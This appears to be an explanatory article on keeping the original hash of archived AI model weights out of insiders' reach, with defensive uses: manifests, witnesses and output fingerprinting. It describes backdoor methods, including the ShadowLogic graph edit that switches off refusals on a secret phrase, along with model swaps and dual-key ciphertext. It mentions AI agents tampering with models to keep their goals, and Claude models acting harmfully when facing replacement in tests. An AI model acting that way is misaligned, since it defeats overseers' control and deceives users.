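# Protecting the Original Hash of Archived AI Model Weights from Insiders

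## Why a hash kept with the archive can be rewritten

The weights of an AI model are the numbers its training produced. A language model predicts the next word of a text by running the text through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the multipliers. They hold what the model learned, so anyone who has the weights and the comparatively short program that uses them has the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, usually spread over many files.

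A developer that withdraws a model from service can keep the model's weights and record their cryptographic hash, a short string computed from every byte. Years later, someone can compute the hash again and compare it with the record. A match can show that nothing has changed only if the recorded hash is still the original one. But the organization that holds the weights (the keeper) usually holds the record too, so an insider, meaning any person or AI agent with legitimate access to the weights or the keeper's records, may be able to change both. Protecting the original hash means putting it where no insider, including the keeper's leadership, can reach it.

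### Why developers keep retired models

Storing an old model's files costs much less than serving the model to the public, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, based a policy on that difference. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), the company committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models it deployed for significant internal use from then on, for at least the lifetime of the company.

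Anthropic gave four reasons for committing to preserve model weights. Some users value a particular model and lose it when a newer one replaces it. Researchers still have a lot to learn from past models, especially by comparing them with current ones. In safety tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic thought a less final kind of retirement might make such behavior less likely. Finally, models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects, which the company called its most speculative reason. The blogger thezvi wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that these steps went beyond what other AI labs were doing.

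The wording has changed since. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants its models to have, Anthropic makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights. It also says it will try to find a way to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist. The current short form is on Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, where, as of early December 2026, the company committed to "long-term preservation of model weights" and said it hoped to make past models public again. The archive keeps growing. The page listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retired on November 30, 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 as due to follow in January 2027.

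A retired model can stay in use. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, on January 5, 2026, and paying users kept access to it afterwards.

The 2025 commitment gives outsiders no way to confirm that the preserved weights are the original ones, although most of its reasons for preserving them depend on their being original. A researcher who compares a 2024 model with a 2030 one will draw false conclusions if somebody has secretly retrained the older model. Users who regain access to a model they liked will want it unchanged, and so will anyone who takes the model's own interests seriously.

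### Hashes, signatures and trees

A hash function takes a string of bits of any length and returns a string of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, a widely used standard, returns 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters, whether the input is one word or two terabytes of weights. The digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the H gives a digest that begins 185f8db3, and the remaining characters are no more alike.

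Ordinary checksums work in a similar way but serve another purpose. They detect accidental errors, as IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* explains, and their designers did not build them to resist deliberate manipulation. A cryptographic hash function has to hold up against somebody who is trying to fool it. The glossary entry NIST's *Cryptographic hash function*, from the US standards agency, lists the properties that this requires:

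- **Preimage resistance:** given a digest, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.
- **Second-preimage resistance:** given one input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same digest.
- **Collision resistance:** nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs that share a digest.

There are far more possible files than digests, so some different files must have the same digest. The claim is only that nobody can feasibly find them.

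Second-preimage resistance protects an archive against an insider who arrives after the keeper has recorded the digest. The original file is fixed by then, so a substitute must match that one digest, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ brute-force attempts with a sound 256-bit hash function. Collision resistance protects against an insider who prepares the weights before they are archived. This insider can generate many variants of both the honest file and a doctored one until an honest variant and a doctored variant have the same digest, then archive the honest one and swap in the doctored one later. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files, this takes only about 2¹²⁸ attempts. That is still infeasible against SHA-256, but collision resistance tends to fail first as a hash function ages, and an archive that suspects its own staff needs it.

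A digital signature ties a digest to the holder of a key. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes the signature from the secret key and a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the secret key signed exactly that message. The message is usually a digest, which stands in for the whole file. A valid signature does not show when the digest was signed.

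If the keeper hashes all the weights in a single pass, checking one file requires all the others too. A Merkle tree avoids this. As an example, suppose an archive has four files, A, B, C and D, and the keeper uses a hash function H. The symbol ‖ means joining two strings end to end.

```
                 r = H(p ‖ q)
                /            \
      p = H(a ‖ b)          q = H(c ‖ d)
       /       \             /       \
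  a = H(A)   b = H(B)   c = H(C)   d = H(D)
```

The keeper hashes each of the four files, hashes the digests in pairs, and then hashes the two results together. The final hash, r, is the root, and it commits to all four files.

Now suppose a researcher has file C and a trustworthy copy of r, and wants to know whether C belongs to the archive. The keeper supplies two digests, d and p. The researcher computes c from the file, then q from c and d, then the hash of p and q, and compares the result with r. If C differs from the original by a single bit, c comes out different, then q, then the final value. To pass off an altered C, a cheat would need false values of d or p that somehow lead back to r, which would mean finding a collision in H at one of the steps. Two digests are enough for a tree of four files, and twenty are enough for a million, since every extra level doubles the number of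 files. (Real designs also add a different prefix when hashing a file than when hashing a pair of digests, so that nobody can present the string a ‖ b as if it were a file.)

All of this relies on the researcher's copy of r being the right one.

### The rewriting attack

Let W be the archived weights and H(W) the reference digest, the one that the keeper recorded when it archived them. Both are on systems that one insider can write to. The insider does the following:

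1. alters the weights, which gives a new version W′;
2. computes the digest H(W′);
3. overwrites the stored H(W) with H(W′).

Every later check computes the digest of W′, finds the same value in the record, and passes. The insider doesn't need to break SHA-256's second-preimage resistance, because W′ doesn't have to match the old digest. A Merkle tree doesn't prevent this either, because after changing one file, the insider can recompute that file's digest and the few values between it and the root, and then replace the root.

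Computing a new digest takes hours at most, even for a very large model. Replacing every copy of the old one takes more work, because a copy may survive on a backup tape or in an old email to a colleague, where a careless insider will miss it. An archive with many scattered copies of its reference digest is therefore safer than one with a single copy. But this protection is unreliable, because a stray digest in an email is weak evidence against an official record that differs, and an executive who wants the old copies gone can have them deleted under a new retention policy.

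A similar attack took place in February 2016, on software downloads instead of weights. The target was the website of Linux Mint, a free operating system. *Trouble at Linux Mint* (Corbet, 2016) describes how attackers got into the site through a flaw in the publishing software WordPress and pointed the download page at a version with a back door. After the project restored the site, they got in again the next day.

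The project also published checksums for its files, but accounts conflict on whether the bad file matched them. gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised* says the attacker changed the checksum on the site so that the bad file would verify. Hackaday's *Linux Mint Hacked Briefly* (2016) says the checksums did not match, and anyone who compared them should have noticed. There were two break-ins, so the accounts could both be right. Either way, as micahflee writes in *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums*, whoever can change the download link on a page can change the checksum at the same time, however good the hash function.

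The remedy in that post is a digital signature, which would have worked for Linux Mint because the project signed its checksum files. CNCF's *Hacked Linux Mint*, an entry in an open-source foundation's catalog of such attacks, notes that the attackers compromised the publishing infrastructure but not the developers' keys. They could put any file and any checksum on the page, but they could not sign them, so a user who checked the signature would have caught the fraud. This protection depended on the attackers being outsiders, whereas an insider who tampers with an archive of model weights may have the signing key.

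### What the keeper's own safeguards achieve

If the keeper signs the reference digest, an engineer who can write to the archive but cannot use the signing key can no longer replace the digest without leaving an invalid signature. Anyone who can use the key, or order its use, can still sign H(W′), and the new signature will be as valid as the old one. The signer also chooses any date in the signed statement, so a keeper can sign a statement in 2030 that gives the archiving date as 2026, and verifying the signature will not reveal the false date. If somebody outside still has the original signed statement, the keeper will find it hard to explain two valid signatures on different digests for the same archive. In that case the outside copy constrains the keeper, and the signature prevents the keeper from disowning it.

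Hardware has the same limit. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance published by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, advises developers to make hashes and encrypted copies of each model release and archive them in a tamper-proof location. It recommends storing the hash values or encryption keys in a secure vault or a hardware security module, a device that holds keys and does not let them out. The stated purpose is to keep the keys apart from the encrypted model, so that someone who breaks into one place does not get both. This protects the developer against thieves and most of its staff, but not against the staff member who administers the vault or that person's superior. Either can enter a new hash value, or buy a second vault and declare it to be the real one.

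Write-once storage looks more promising because no one can overwrite H(W) once it is on the disk. But an insider can still write H(W′) to a blank write-once disk, put the old label on it, and destroy the original. A later verifier would see a genuine, unaltered disk and have no way of knowing when it was written or that another disk had ever existed.

The keeper could also require two or more people to approve any change to the archive. A lone insider would then have to find an accomplice, which is a real obstacle, but a much smaller one for a chief executive who appoints the approvers.

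All these measures are worth having because each reduces the number of people who could rewrite the record. But none can prevent the keeper itself from rewriting it, because the keeper owns the equipment, employs the staff and sets the rules.

### Who the insider might be

How much this matters depends on who might want to alter an archived model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret or unauthorized changes to AI systems, gives the fullest treatment of this question for AI developers. It distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion ranges from a political slant, to a back door activated by a trigger phrase, to a "secret loyalty", in which the model schemes for someone's benefit without needing a trigger.

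Most of the report concerns poisoned training data, which it describes as the main route to such changes. It treats crude edits to finished weights, such as adding random noise, as less of a concern because they leave visible traces. The exception is a "model swap attack", in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the legitimate one. This is the main concern for an archive. A swapped model can stay in storage unused for years and does no harm until somebody brings it back into service or studies it as a historical record.

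Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers, behind nation-states, though they note that the two overlap when a foreign service recruits an employee. The insiders differ a good deal in what they can reach:

- *Junior researchers and engineers* work directly with training pipelines and weights, and their actions attract less attention in the organization than an executive's. They usually lack authority over the signing key or the vault, so the keeper's internal safeguards work best against them.
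- *Administrators* of storage and backup systems are not a separate type in the report, but they fit its description of employees with legitimate access and knowledge of the gaps in monitoring. An administrator may be able to rewrite the weights, the record and the access logs together.
- *Executives* worry Banerjee and Aarne in particular. Senior leaders often have the authority to override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review that would otherwise catch them. The report cites the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents for concentrated power without accountability.
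- *AI agents* with access to a developer's systems might tamper with a model to preserve or spread goals of their own. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time probably could not do this but might soon. Anthropic has meanwhile published examples of unintended actions that Claude took during evaluations and internal use.

An executive might also have a simpler motive than secret loyalty. If a retired model did something that exposes the company to a lawsuit, its archived weights are evidence, and retraining them slightly so that the behavior no longer appears would destroy that evidence.

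Banerjee and Aarne recommend guarding against model swaps with checksums of the weights, signed checkpoints, and verification at each stage of development. They also want periodic checks that the model being served matches a reference hash, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They point out that this is much harder during training, when the weights change constantly and so have no stable hash. An archived model is easier to check because its bytes should never change again. But the check assumes that nobody has altered the reference hash. That may be reasonable when the threat is an outside attacker or a junior engineer, but the hash needs its own protection against the executives whom the same report singles out.

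### Five tests for an anchor

The archive also needs an anchor, which is evidence of the reference digest and its date, held where the insider cannot change it. An anchor might be a notary's signed statement, a newspaper notice or an entry in a public log. These differ a lot in cost and strength, and a reader can compare them by asking five questions.

1. **Does the evidence fix the exact bytes?** A press release about the preservation of a model does not. A digest from a sound hash function does, as long as it covers every file that matters.
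2. **Does it fix a date?** It should show that the digest existed by a certain day, on better authority than the keeper's word. Otherwise an insider can alter the weights in 2030 and produce a fresh record that bears the date 2026.
3. **Does it lie outside the insider's control?** The answer depends on the insider. A vault that an engineer cannot open passes this test for the engineer and fails it for the chief executive. It is more useful to ask who would have to collude with whom to change the evidence.
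4. **Does it single out one digest?** A keeper could prepare an original and a doctored version on the same day, lodge one digest with each of two outsiders, and later produce whichever suits it. Both pieces of evidence would be genuine, correctly dated and out of the keeper's hands. Something has to show that the archive had only one reference digest.
5. **Does it remain checkable?** Anthropic's commitment runs for at least the lifetime of the company, which could be many decades. Somebody must still be able to find the evidence at the end of that time, and the cryptography behind it must still hold.

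## What the hash must cover and what publishing it reveals

An anchor protects only the bytes that went into the reference digest. If the keeper hashed the weights but left out the file that specifies how the software uses them, an insider can change that file and every later check will still pass. The keeper must therefore decide which files the digest covers, how to combine them, and whether to hash them before or after encryption. The keeper must also consider what outsiders, some of whom may hold stolen weights, could learn from a published digest.

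### From many files to one digest

A large model is stored as a folder of files. The keeper could join the files end to end and hash the result, but computers list files in different orders, and a different order gives a different digest for the same model. Joining also erases the boundaries between files, so two files containing "ab" and "c" give the same digest as two files containing "a" and "bc".

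A manifest solves both problems. The keeper hashes each file, lists every file's path with its digest, sorts the list by a fixed rule such as alphabetical order, and hashes the list. That last hash is the reference digest, and it changes if anyone alters, renames, adds or removes a file.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, has a standard format for such lists called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an OMS file as containing a list of the model's files, each with its hash, and one digital signature over the whole list. The OMS file is stored alongside the model's files, so signing does not change them. NVIDIA reports in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog this way since March 2025. The signature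 is less useful to an archive that distrusts its own staff, since an insider may have the key, but the archive can still use the list and keep the list's digest where the insider cannot alter it.

Signing every file separately would be weaker because, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out, users could mix and match signed files. An insider could replace one file in an archived model with the corresponding signed file from another version, and every file would still have a valid signature.

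Careless checking can bring this weakness back. In *Add in-toto format with hashes of files as subjects*, a note on a change to the signing software, Maruseac warned that some tools only look up each file's hash in the list. Such a tool can miss a renamed file, two files with swapped names, or a deleted file. The verifier has to rebuild the entire list and compare it with the original. The signing software does this, and verification failed when Red Hat deleted a signed model's configuration file.

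Verification must also detect extra files. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the free software that implements OMS, skips git version-control files by default. Sigstore's *Releases* page lists an option, new in version 1.1.0, to ignore any file in the folder that is not in the manifest. This is convenient in daily work but wrong for an archive, because some programs that load models use a fixed order of preference when a folder contains two formats. An insider could therefore leave the original weights untouched and add a doctored set in the preferred format.

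The keeper must also record exactly how it computed the digests, because a verifier in 2050 who missed a detail of the method would get a mismatch on unaltered weights. For example, hashing a file in one-gigabyte pieces gives different digests from hashing it whole. The experimental format in Maruseac's note labeled every digest "sha256" and put the name of the actual algorithm in a separate annotation. An extra space in the manifest would also change its hash, so *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, advises putting the manifest into one canonical form before signing it.

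The checking software can also wrongly report success. Version 1.0.1 of Sigstore's tool fixed a bug that made the command-line program do this when verification had failed. An archive should therefore keep a description of its hashing procedure that is simple enough for someone to write an independent program from it.

### A terabyte in 200 files

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, in 200 files of five gigabytes each, and ten small files come with them. The manifest looks like this, with h₁ to h₂₁₀ as the files' SHA-256 digests:

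```
config.json                          h₁
model-00001-of-00200.safetensors     h₂
model-00002-of-00200.safetensors     h₃
...
tokenizer.json                       h₂₁₀

reference digest = H(the whole list)
```

Each line of the manifest holds a path of perhaps 40 characters and a 64-character digest, so the manifest is about 22 kilobytes. The reference digest is 64 characters long and would fit in a newspaper notice.

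Hashing time depends mostly on the machine. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimated that an ordinary processor would need 50 to 100 hours to compute SHA-256 over 10,000 models averaging 50 gigabytes. That is 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes a second, or 6 to 12 minutes for a terabyte. They also report that 100 gigabytes can take several minutes, which would mean half an hour or more for a terabyte.

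Actual timings vary even more widely. In a single test run of an early version, Sigstore's developers signed a 14-gigabyte model in 2.1 seconds on a machine with 48 virtual processors, and in about two minutes on one with two. At those speeds the terabyte would take two and a half minutes or two and a half hours. The faster figure is probably optimistic, because that machine's 200 gigabytes of memory could have held the whole model, whereas a terabyte would have to be read from disk. Some newer hash functions are so fast that the disks become the limit. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports that BLAKE3 reached 400 gigabits a second on a 32-core server with the data already in memory, which is a terabyte in 20 seconds.

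Research on faster hashing mostly serves companies that want to check a model every time they load it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) runs the hashing on graphics processors, up to 269 times as fast as on an ordinary processor. It argues that insider attacks call for such frequent checks, and cites an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance. An archive that hashes a model once and rechecks it every year can use an ordinary server, so it has no need to leave files out of the hash to save time.

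Separate digests for each file also save work later. If a full check fails, the manifest shows which files differ.

### What belongs in the manifest besides the weights

A model's computational graph determines what the model does with its weights by specifying which operations to apply and in what order. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) showed that someone who can edit the graph can install a backdoor without retraining the model or changing its existing weights.

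They used ONNX, a common format for exchanging models. They ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts through a model and recorded its activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes. They averaged the activations for each group and found the layer where the two averages were furthest apart. Shifting the activations along the difference between those averages stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. They then added steps to the model's graph of operations that check the prompt for a secret phrase and apply the shift only if it is present. They disguised the check as a matrix multiplication, the most common operation in such a graph.

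The researchers tested this on two small language models, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, using harmful requests from a standard test set. Before the change, neither model complied with any of the requests. With the secret phrase, the attack succeeded on 62% of the requests for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama. Responses took about 1.2% longer, and the models behaved normally without the phrase.

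Schulz and colleagues conclude that traditional checksums are ineffective against this attack, and recommend hashing or signing the full graph. Their conclusion applies only to checksums that cover just the weights. The attack adds operations and a constant to the graph, so a digest of every byte of the graph will change. But large ONNX models keep their weights in separate files, and a keeper that hashed only those files would miss the backdoor.

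Other small files can do similar damage, so a manifest should also cover:

- the *tokenizer*, which cuts text into numbered pieces before the model reads it (if an insider swaps two numbers, the model reads one word as another);
- the *configuration*, which sets the number of layers and various numerical constants, some of which can make a model worse without causing an error;
- the *prompt template* and any standing instructions that the software wraps around a user's message;
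- any *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that adjust the main ones;
- the *program code* that loads and runs the model. As Google noted when it announced the first stable version of the signing library, attackers can also exploit some file formats to run code of their own.

Graphics processors and their drivers can slightly affect a model's output, but they cannot go into a manifest. The keeper can at least record which ones it used.

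Even a complete manifest cannot reveal changes that an insider made before the files were hashed. The Coalition for Secure AI warns of tampering between the end of training and publication, and advises producers to sign a model as early as possible. The manifest also cannot show whether the hashed files are the model that the public used. Someone with access to both would have to check that.

### Hashing before or after encryption

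A careful keeper encrypts its archive, so it can hash either the original files (the plaintext) or the encrypted ones (the ciphertext).

A ciphertext digest is easier to check, because a storage company or an auditor can hash the encrypted files every month without having the key or seeing the weights. But if the keeper re-encrypts the archive under a new key, as good security practice may require, all the encrypted bytes change and the digest no longer matches. A plaintext digest stays valid after re-encryption, but checking it requires decrypting the weights, which the keeper will let few people do.

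Less obviously, a ciphertext digest may also not fix what the ciphertext decrypts to. Many common encryption modes, including AES-GCM, stretch the key into a long random-looking string and combine it with the file bit by bit, so decrypting with a different key gives different bytes. To catch wrong keys and altered files, the mode attaches a short authentication tag computed from the key and the ciphertext. Someone who doesn't know the key cannot produce a valid tag. But the formula for the tag is simple enough that an insider who chooses the keys can pick two and then adjust one block of the ciphertext so that the same tag is valid under both. Cryptographers say such a mode is not key-committing.

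An insider could use this to prepare a single encrypted file that decrypts to the real weights with one key and to doctored weights with another. But ciphertext that decrypts to real weights under the first key decrypts to noise under the second, so each version needs its own part of the file. The software then has to skip the noise, which is easy with some file formats and hard with others. The file is also about twice as large as it should be, which an alert auditor might notice. And the insider has to build it before the keeper anchors the digest, because once the ciphertext is fixed, finding a second key that decrypts it to a working model is infeasible.

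A keeper can close this gap by anchoring the plaintext digest as well. People without the key can then use the ciphertext digest for routine checks, and the plaintext digest can be used to establish which weights are genuine if a dispute arises. A keeper that doesn't want to anchor the plaintext digest can instead use a key-committing encryption mode, or anchor a hash of the randomly chosen key alongside the ciphertext digest.

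### What a published digest discloses

The hash function is preimage-resistant, so an outsider who has only a digest can do no better than guess the file and check whether the hash matches, which is infeasible for a terabyte of weights.

It may be possible to guess the contents of a small file from its digest. A configuration file is mostly standard text plus a few numbers, such as the number and width of the model's layers. If the keeper published the whole manifest, a competitor could hash thousands of plausible configurations and look for one that matches the listed digest. Even without guessing, a competitor could roughly infer the model's size from the number of files, and could tell that two models use the same tokenizer if their tokenizer digests match. The keeper should therefore publish only the reference digest and keep the manifest private until somebody needs to check it.

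Publishing even the reference digest alone helps anyone who has a leaked copy of the complete archive. They can rebuild the manifest, hash it, and check whether every bit of the copy matches the original. A thief could use this to convince a buyer that the copy is genuine. The digest adds less if the public can already use the model, because the buyer can put the same questions to the stolen copy and the public version and compare the answers. However, that comparison would not rule out a hidden backdoor, and the buyer cannot make it at all if the developer never released the model.

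Outsiders can also learn from the number and dates of the published digests. Anthropic's preservation commitment covers major internal models as well as released ones, so if it published one digest for each archived model, outsiders could count the unreleased ones and see when it archived them.

### Salted commitments

A keeper can prevent outsiders from testing leaked copies by publishing a salted commitment instead of the digest. It picks a random string of 256 bits, the salt s, and keeps it secret. If d is the reference digest, the keeper publishes

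c = H(s ‖ d)

and later opens the commitment by giving a verifier s and d. The verifier hashes them together, compares the result with c, and then checks the weights against d.

The commitment hides d because a person with a leaked copy can compute d but cannot compute c without the salt. To test whether the copy matches, they would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ salts. With a 20-bit salt, about a million tries would be enough. The commitment also binds the keeper, because opening c with the digest d′ of doctored weights would require a salt s′ for which H(s′ ‖ d′) equals H(s ‖ d), which is a collision in the hash function.

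The salt has to survive for as long as the archive, because without it nobody can connect the published value to any weights. An insider could alter the weights, delete the salt, and call the deletion an accident, and nobody could then use the published value to detect the change. With a plain digest, the check would still expose it. The keeper should therefore give copies of the salt to outsiders when it makes the commitment, or split the salt into shares so that, for example, any three of five holders can reconstruct it. It should not store the salt with the weights, because a thief who copied both could prove that the copy was genuine.

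Every check also reduces secrecy, because a verifier who receives the salt can test leaked copies from then on and can pass the salt to others. If the keeper publishes the salt to settle a dispute, the commitment reveals as much as a plain digest would have.

Salting does not hide how many models there are. A keeper could hide the number by publishing a single Merkle root on the first of every month, computed over a fixed number of commitments, some of them random dummies. But an insider could then commit to both the original and a doctored version, open either one later, and claim the other was a dummy, so the record would no longer single out one digest. To prevent this, the keeper would eventually have to open every commitment, including the dummies, or show them all to a trusted outsider on the day it made them.

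A plain reference digest is usually the better choice for a model that the public has already used, because it reveals little that would help a thief and has no salt that could be lost. A salted commitment makes more sense for an unreleased model, provided that someone the keeper doesn't control also holds the salt.

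## Witnesses present when the weights are archived

The most direct way to put the reference digest beyond an insider's reach is to have outsiders attend the archiving and sign a dated statement about it. These outsiders, called archival witnesses, keep the statements in their own files, where each one serves as an anchor. What an anchor proves depends on what the witnesses checked before signing.

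### What a witness can truthfully sign

A witness might sign any of these statements:

- "I was shown this digest" (a receipt statement);
- "I saw it computed from these bytes" (a computation statement);
- "These bytes are the model that was deployed" (an identity statement).

The hard case for all of them is a keeper that cheats from the start. It might register a terabyte of zeros and then preserve the zeros faithfully, so that every later check passes. More plausibly, it might retrain the weights slightly the day before the ceremony to hide some embarrassing behavior. If the witnesses are honest, their statements exclude the following:

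| What the insider does | Receipt | Computation | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the digest after the archiving | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Registers a digest that belongs to no file | possible | excluded | excluded |
| Registers a file of zeros | possible | possible | excluded |
| Registers weights altered the day before | possible | possible | excluded |

A receipt for the digest takes a minute and needs no access to the weights. It fixes the digest and the date, but a keeper that had already deleted the model could submit 64 random characters as the digest, and nobody would notice until the first check against the weights.

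A computation statement rules that out because the witness saw a file that produces the digest. But the statement would still be true if the file contained only zeros. Witnesses can easily detect a file of zeros by having the keeper load the files and asking the model a few questions. A model with the altered weights would still answer fluently, so only an identity statement excludes them, and that statement is only as reliable as its evidence. Even a well-supported identity statement doesn't rule out tampering before deployment, because the tampered model would then be the one the public used.

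Later readers may mistake a witness's receipt for stronger evidence than it is. The witness should therefore write down what they did, with times, machines and file names, instead of signing a general statement that the model is authentic.

### Watching the computation

A witness to the hash computation mostly sees a screen. If the keeper supplies the computer, a doctored program can display any digest, or hash one set of files while another goes into the vault. The people who manage the internet's most important signing key have a similar problem and have documented in detail how they handle it.

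The domain name system turns names such as example.org into network addresses. Its security extension, DNSSEC, lets computers verify the system's answers through a chain of signatures that starts from a single root key. IANA manages this key and, according to its *Key Signing Ceremonies*, usually holds four ceremonies a year with outside members of the internet community present. One of these community representatives describes the job in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). The representative observes the ceremony, inspecting tamper-evident bags and comparing seals and serial numbers, and also holds a physical key to one of the inner boxes. Other people hold the keys to the safes around those boxes, so nobody can reach all the materials alone. The ceremony also needs a quorum.

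IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) shows how much evidence a ceremony can produce in one afternoon. For the ceremony of August 12, 2026, in El Segundo, California, IANA published the planned script, an annotated copy, footage from three cameras, and the logs of the signing computer and its hardware security module. It also published the computer's entire operating system with its SHA-256 hash, so anyone can study the software. The annotated copy matters because ceremonies do not always follow the script. In an account published by LACNIC, one participant said ceremony 57 was the first without exceptions to the script in two years in the role. Witnesses to an archiving should also expect exceptions and sign the annotated script rather than the planned one.

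A keeper could borrow most of this procedure. The witnesses would bring computers running published software, connect the storage read-only, and hash the files with two independently written programs. They would then seal the hashed drives. Because the witnesses' computers would have read a terabyte of secret weights, the keeper can keep the computers in the room and destroy their storage in front of everyone. Ceremony 62 included a similar step, the destruction of two old security modules, for which IANA published a certificate.

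Even in a perfect ceremony, witnesses can verify only what happens in the room. According to CircleID (2023), Verisign prepares the file a month or two before IANA signs it, so the witnesses see the signing but not the preparation. This gap is more serious for model weights. A new key can be any unpredictable number, so witnesses who watch its generation see everything that matters. Model weights exist before the ceremony, so witnesses also need to know whether someone altered them the night before.

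Apple uses an outside observer in a setting closer to AI, when it inspects the Private Cloud Compute servers that process AI requests too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company photographs each server's components at high resolution in the factory, seals the server, and examines it again at the data center. Several Apple teams cross-check the results while an observer unaffiliated with Apple monitors them. The server gets the certificate it needs to receive requests only after this.

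The accounting firm EY (2026) audited this process for the year to April 2026 and judged Apple's controls effective. Because one ceremony may cover thousands of servers, a program runs the five checks that every server must pass. Staff first confirm that they have an approved version of the program. The program can print the queries behind a single check so that a person can repeat it by hand. An archive's hashing program should have this feature too.

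EY vouched for how servers enter Apple's fleet, but not for what model runs on them. It gave no opinion on the integrity of Apple's AI services and did not examine physical security at the three companies whose data centers Apple uses. Apple commissioned the examination, and EY's notice allows other people to read the report only if they agree not to rely on it. Such a statement would be nearly useless to a stranger checking an archive in 2050, so a keeper should ask its witnesses for one that anybody may rely on.

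Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company publishes its servers' software for outside researchers to inspect. Apple therefore depends less on its observer. A keeper of secret weights can't publish them for inspection, so it depends more on its witnesses.

### Matching the archive to the deployed model

An identity statement is easiest to support before the model retires, while the production servers still hold its weights. An auditor with supervised access can pick several of these servers at random, hash their weights without advance notice, and compare the results with the files going into the archive. Advance notice would give a dishonest keeper time to load altered weights onto the servers.

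The bytes of the archived and served weights may differ for innocent reasons. Companies often serve a quantized model, with its numbers rounded to save memory, or rearrange the weights to spread them over many processors. The auditor then has to watch the keeper convert the archived files into the form used on the servers and hash the result. This check works only if the conversion gives the same bytes every time.

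After the model is retired, the auditor has to rely on records of which checkpoint (saved version of the weights) the company served. Engineers have their own reason to keep such records, because they need them to replay a model's output exactly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what a replay requires, starting with the checkpoint and its revision or hash. The list also includes the tokenizer, the prompt's exact bytes, software and driver versions, the number and type of processors, the random-number state, and the other requests in the same batch. The paper adds that a replay can still fail when all of these are recorded.

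However, the keeper also holds the records, and an insider who altered the weights may be able to alter them as well. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), which introduced practical digital timestamping, suggests a defense. A company hashes every document it creates in a day, adds the hashes to a log, and has an outside service timestamp the log each evening. By the time anyone discovers which documents are incriminating, it is too late to change them undetected. If a keeper did this with its deployment records from the day of release, an executive in 2028 could not alter the 2026 entries without the change showing. The simplest version is to timestamp the hash of the weights on release day, before anyone knows how the model might embarrass the company, and to require the archived files to match it.

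The remaining evidence is the model's own output. If the archived weights are the deployed ones, they should reproduce the text that users saved.

### How well outputs identify a model

In the simplest case, the witnesses reproduce the model's output exactly. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service designed so that every honest rerun gives identical bytes, so verification only requires comparing two files. To make this possible, the service fixes the exact versions of the graphics software and drivers, among other things.

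Most services don't work this way. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, and the order can depend on which other requests a server is handling. When two candidates for the next token (a word or piece of a word) are nearly tied, this difference can determine which is chosen, and the texts diverge from there. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though the most likely token was always chosen.

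Their own method tolerates this noise. A model gives every possible next token i a score ℓᵢ. A common sampling procedure adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a temperature T that sets how varied the text is, and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can regenerate it. The verifier runs the recorded text through the reference weights and computes, at each position,

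δ = max(ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓₜ + T·gₜ)

where t is the token in the record. If the verifier would have picked the same token, δ is zero, and otherwise it measures how far the recorded token fell short. With the right weights, over 98% of tokens matched. Averaging δ over 300 tokens separated a model rounded to four bits from the original almost perfectly (above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). Subtler changes took thousands of tokens, and for one model the smallest changes were lost among the differences between types of processor.

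The method requires the weights, the seeds and the sampling code. An outsider rarely has all of these, but an auditor at the keeper's site could have them if the keeper logged the seeds. The method doesn't require a seed for text generated at temperature zero.

A keeper could also save some of the model's probabilities while the model is in service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x", requests one token of output, and records the probabilities of the most likely candidates. The method repeats this several times, averages the logarithm of each probability, and compares the averages with earlier ones. In tests on 58 altered versions of each of five small models, it scored 0.915 on the same scale, against 0.670 for a test that compares generated text. It could also detect a single step of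 fine-tuning, which is encouraging for an archive, where slight retraining is the main worry.

But the method did much worse with LoRA, an inexpensive kind of fine-tuning that trains only an adapter. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. The method also cannot tell a changed model from changed hardware or software, and an auditor who runs an archived model decades later will be using different hardware and software.

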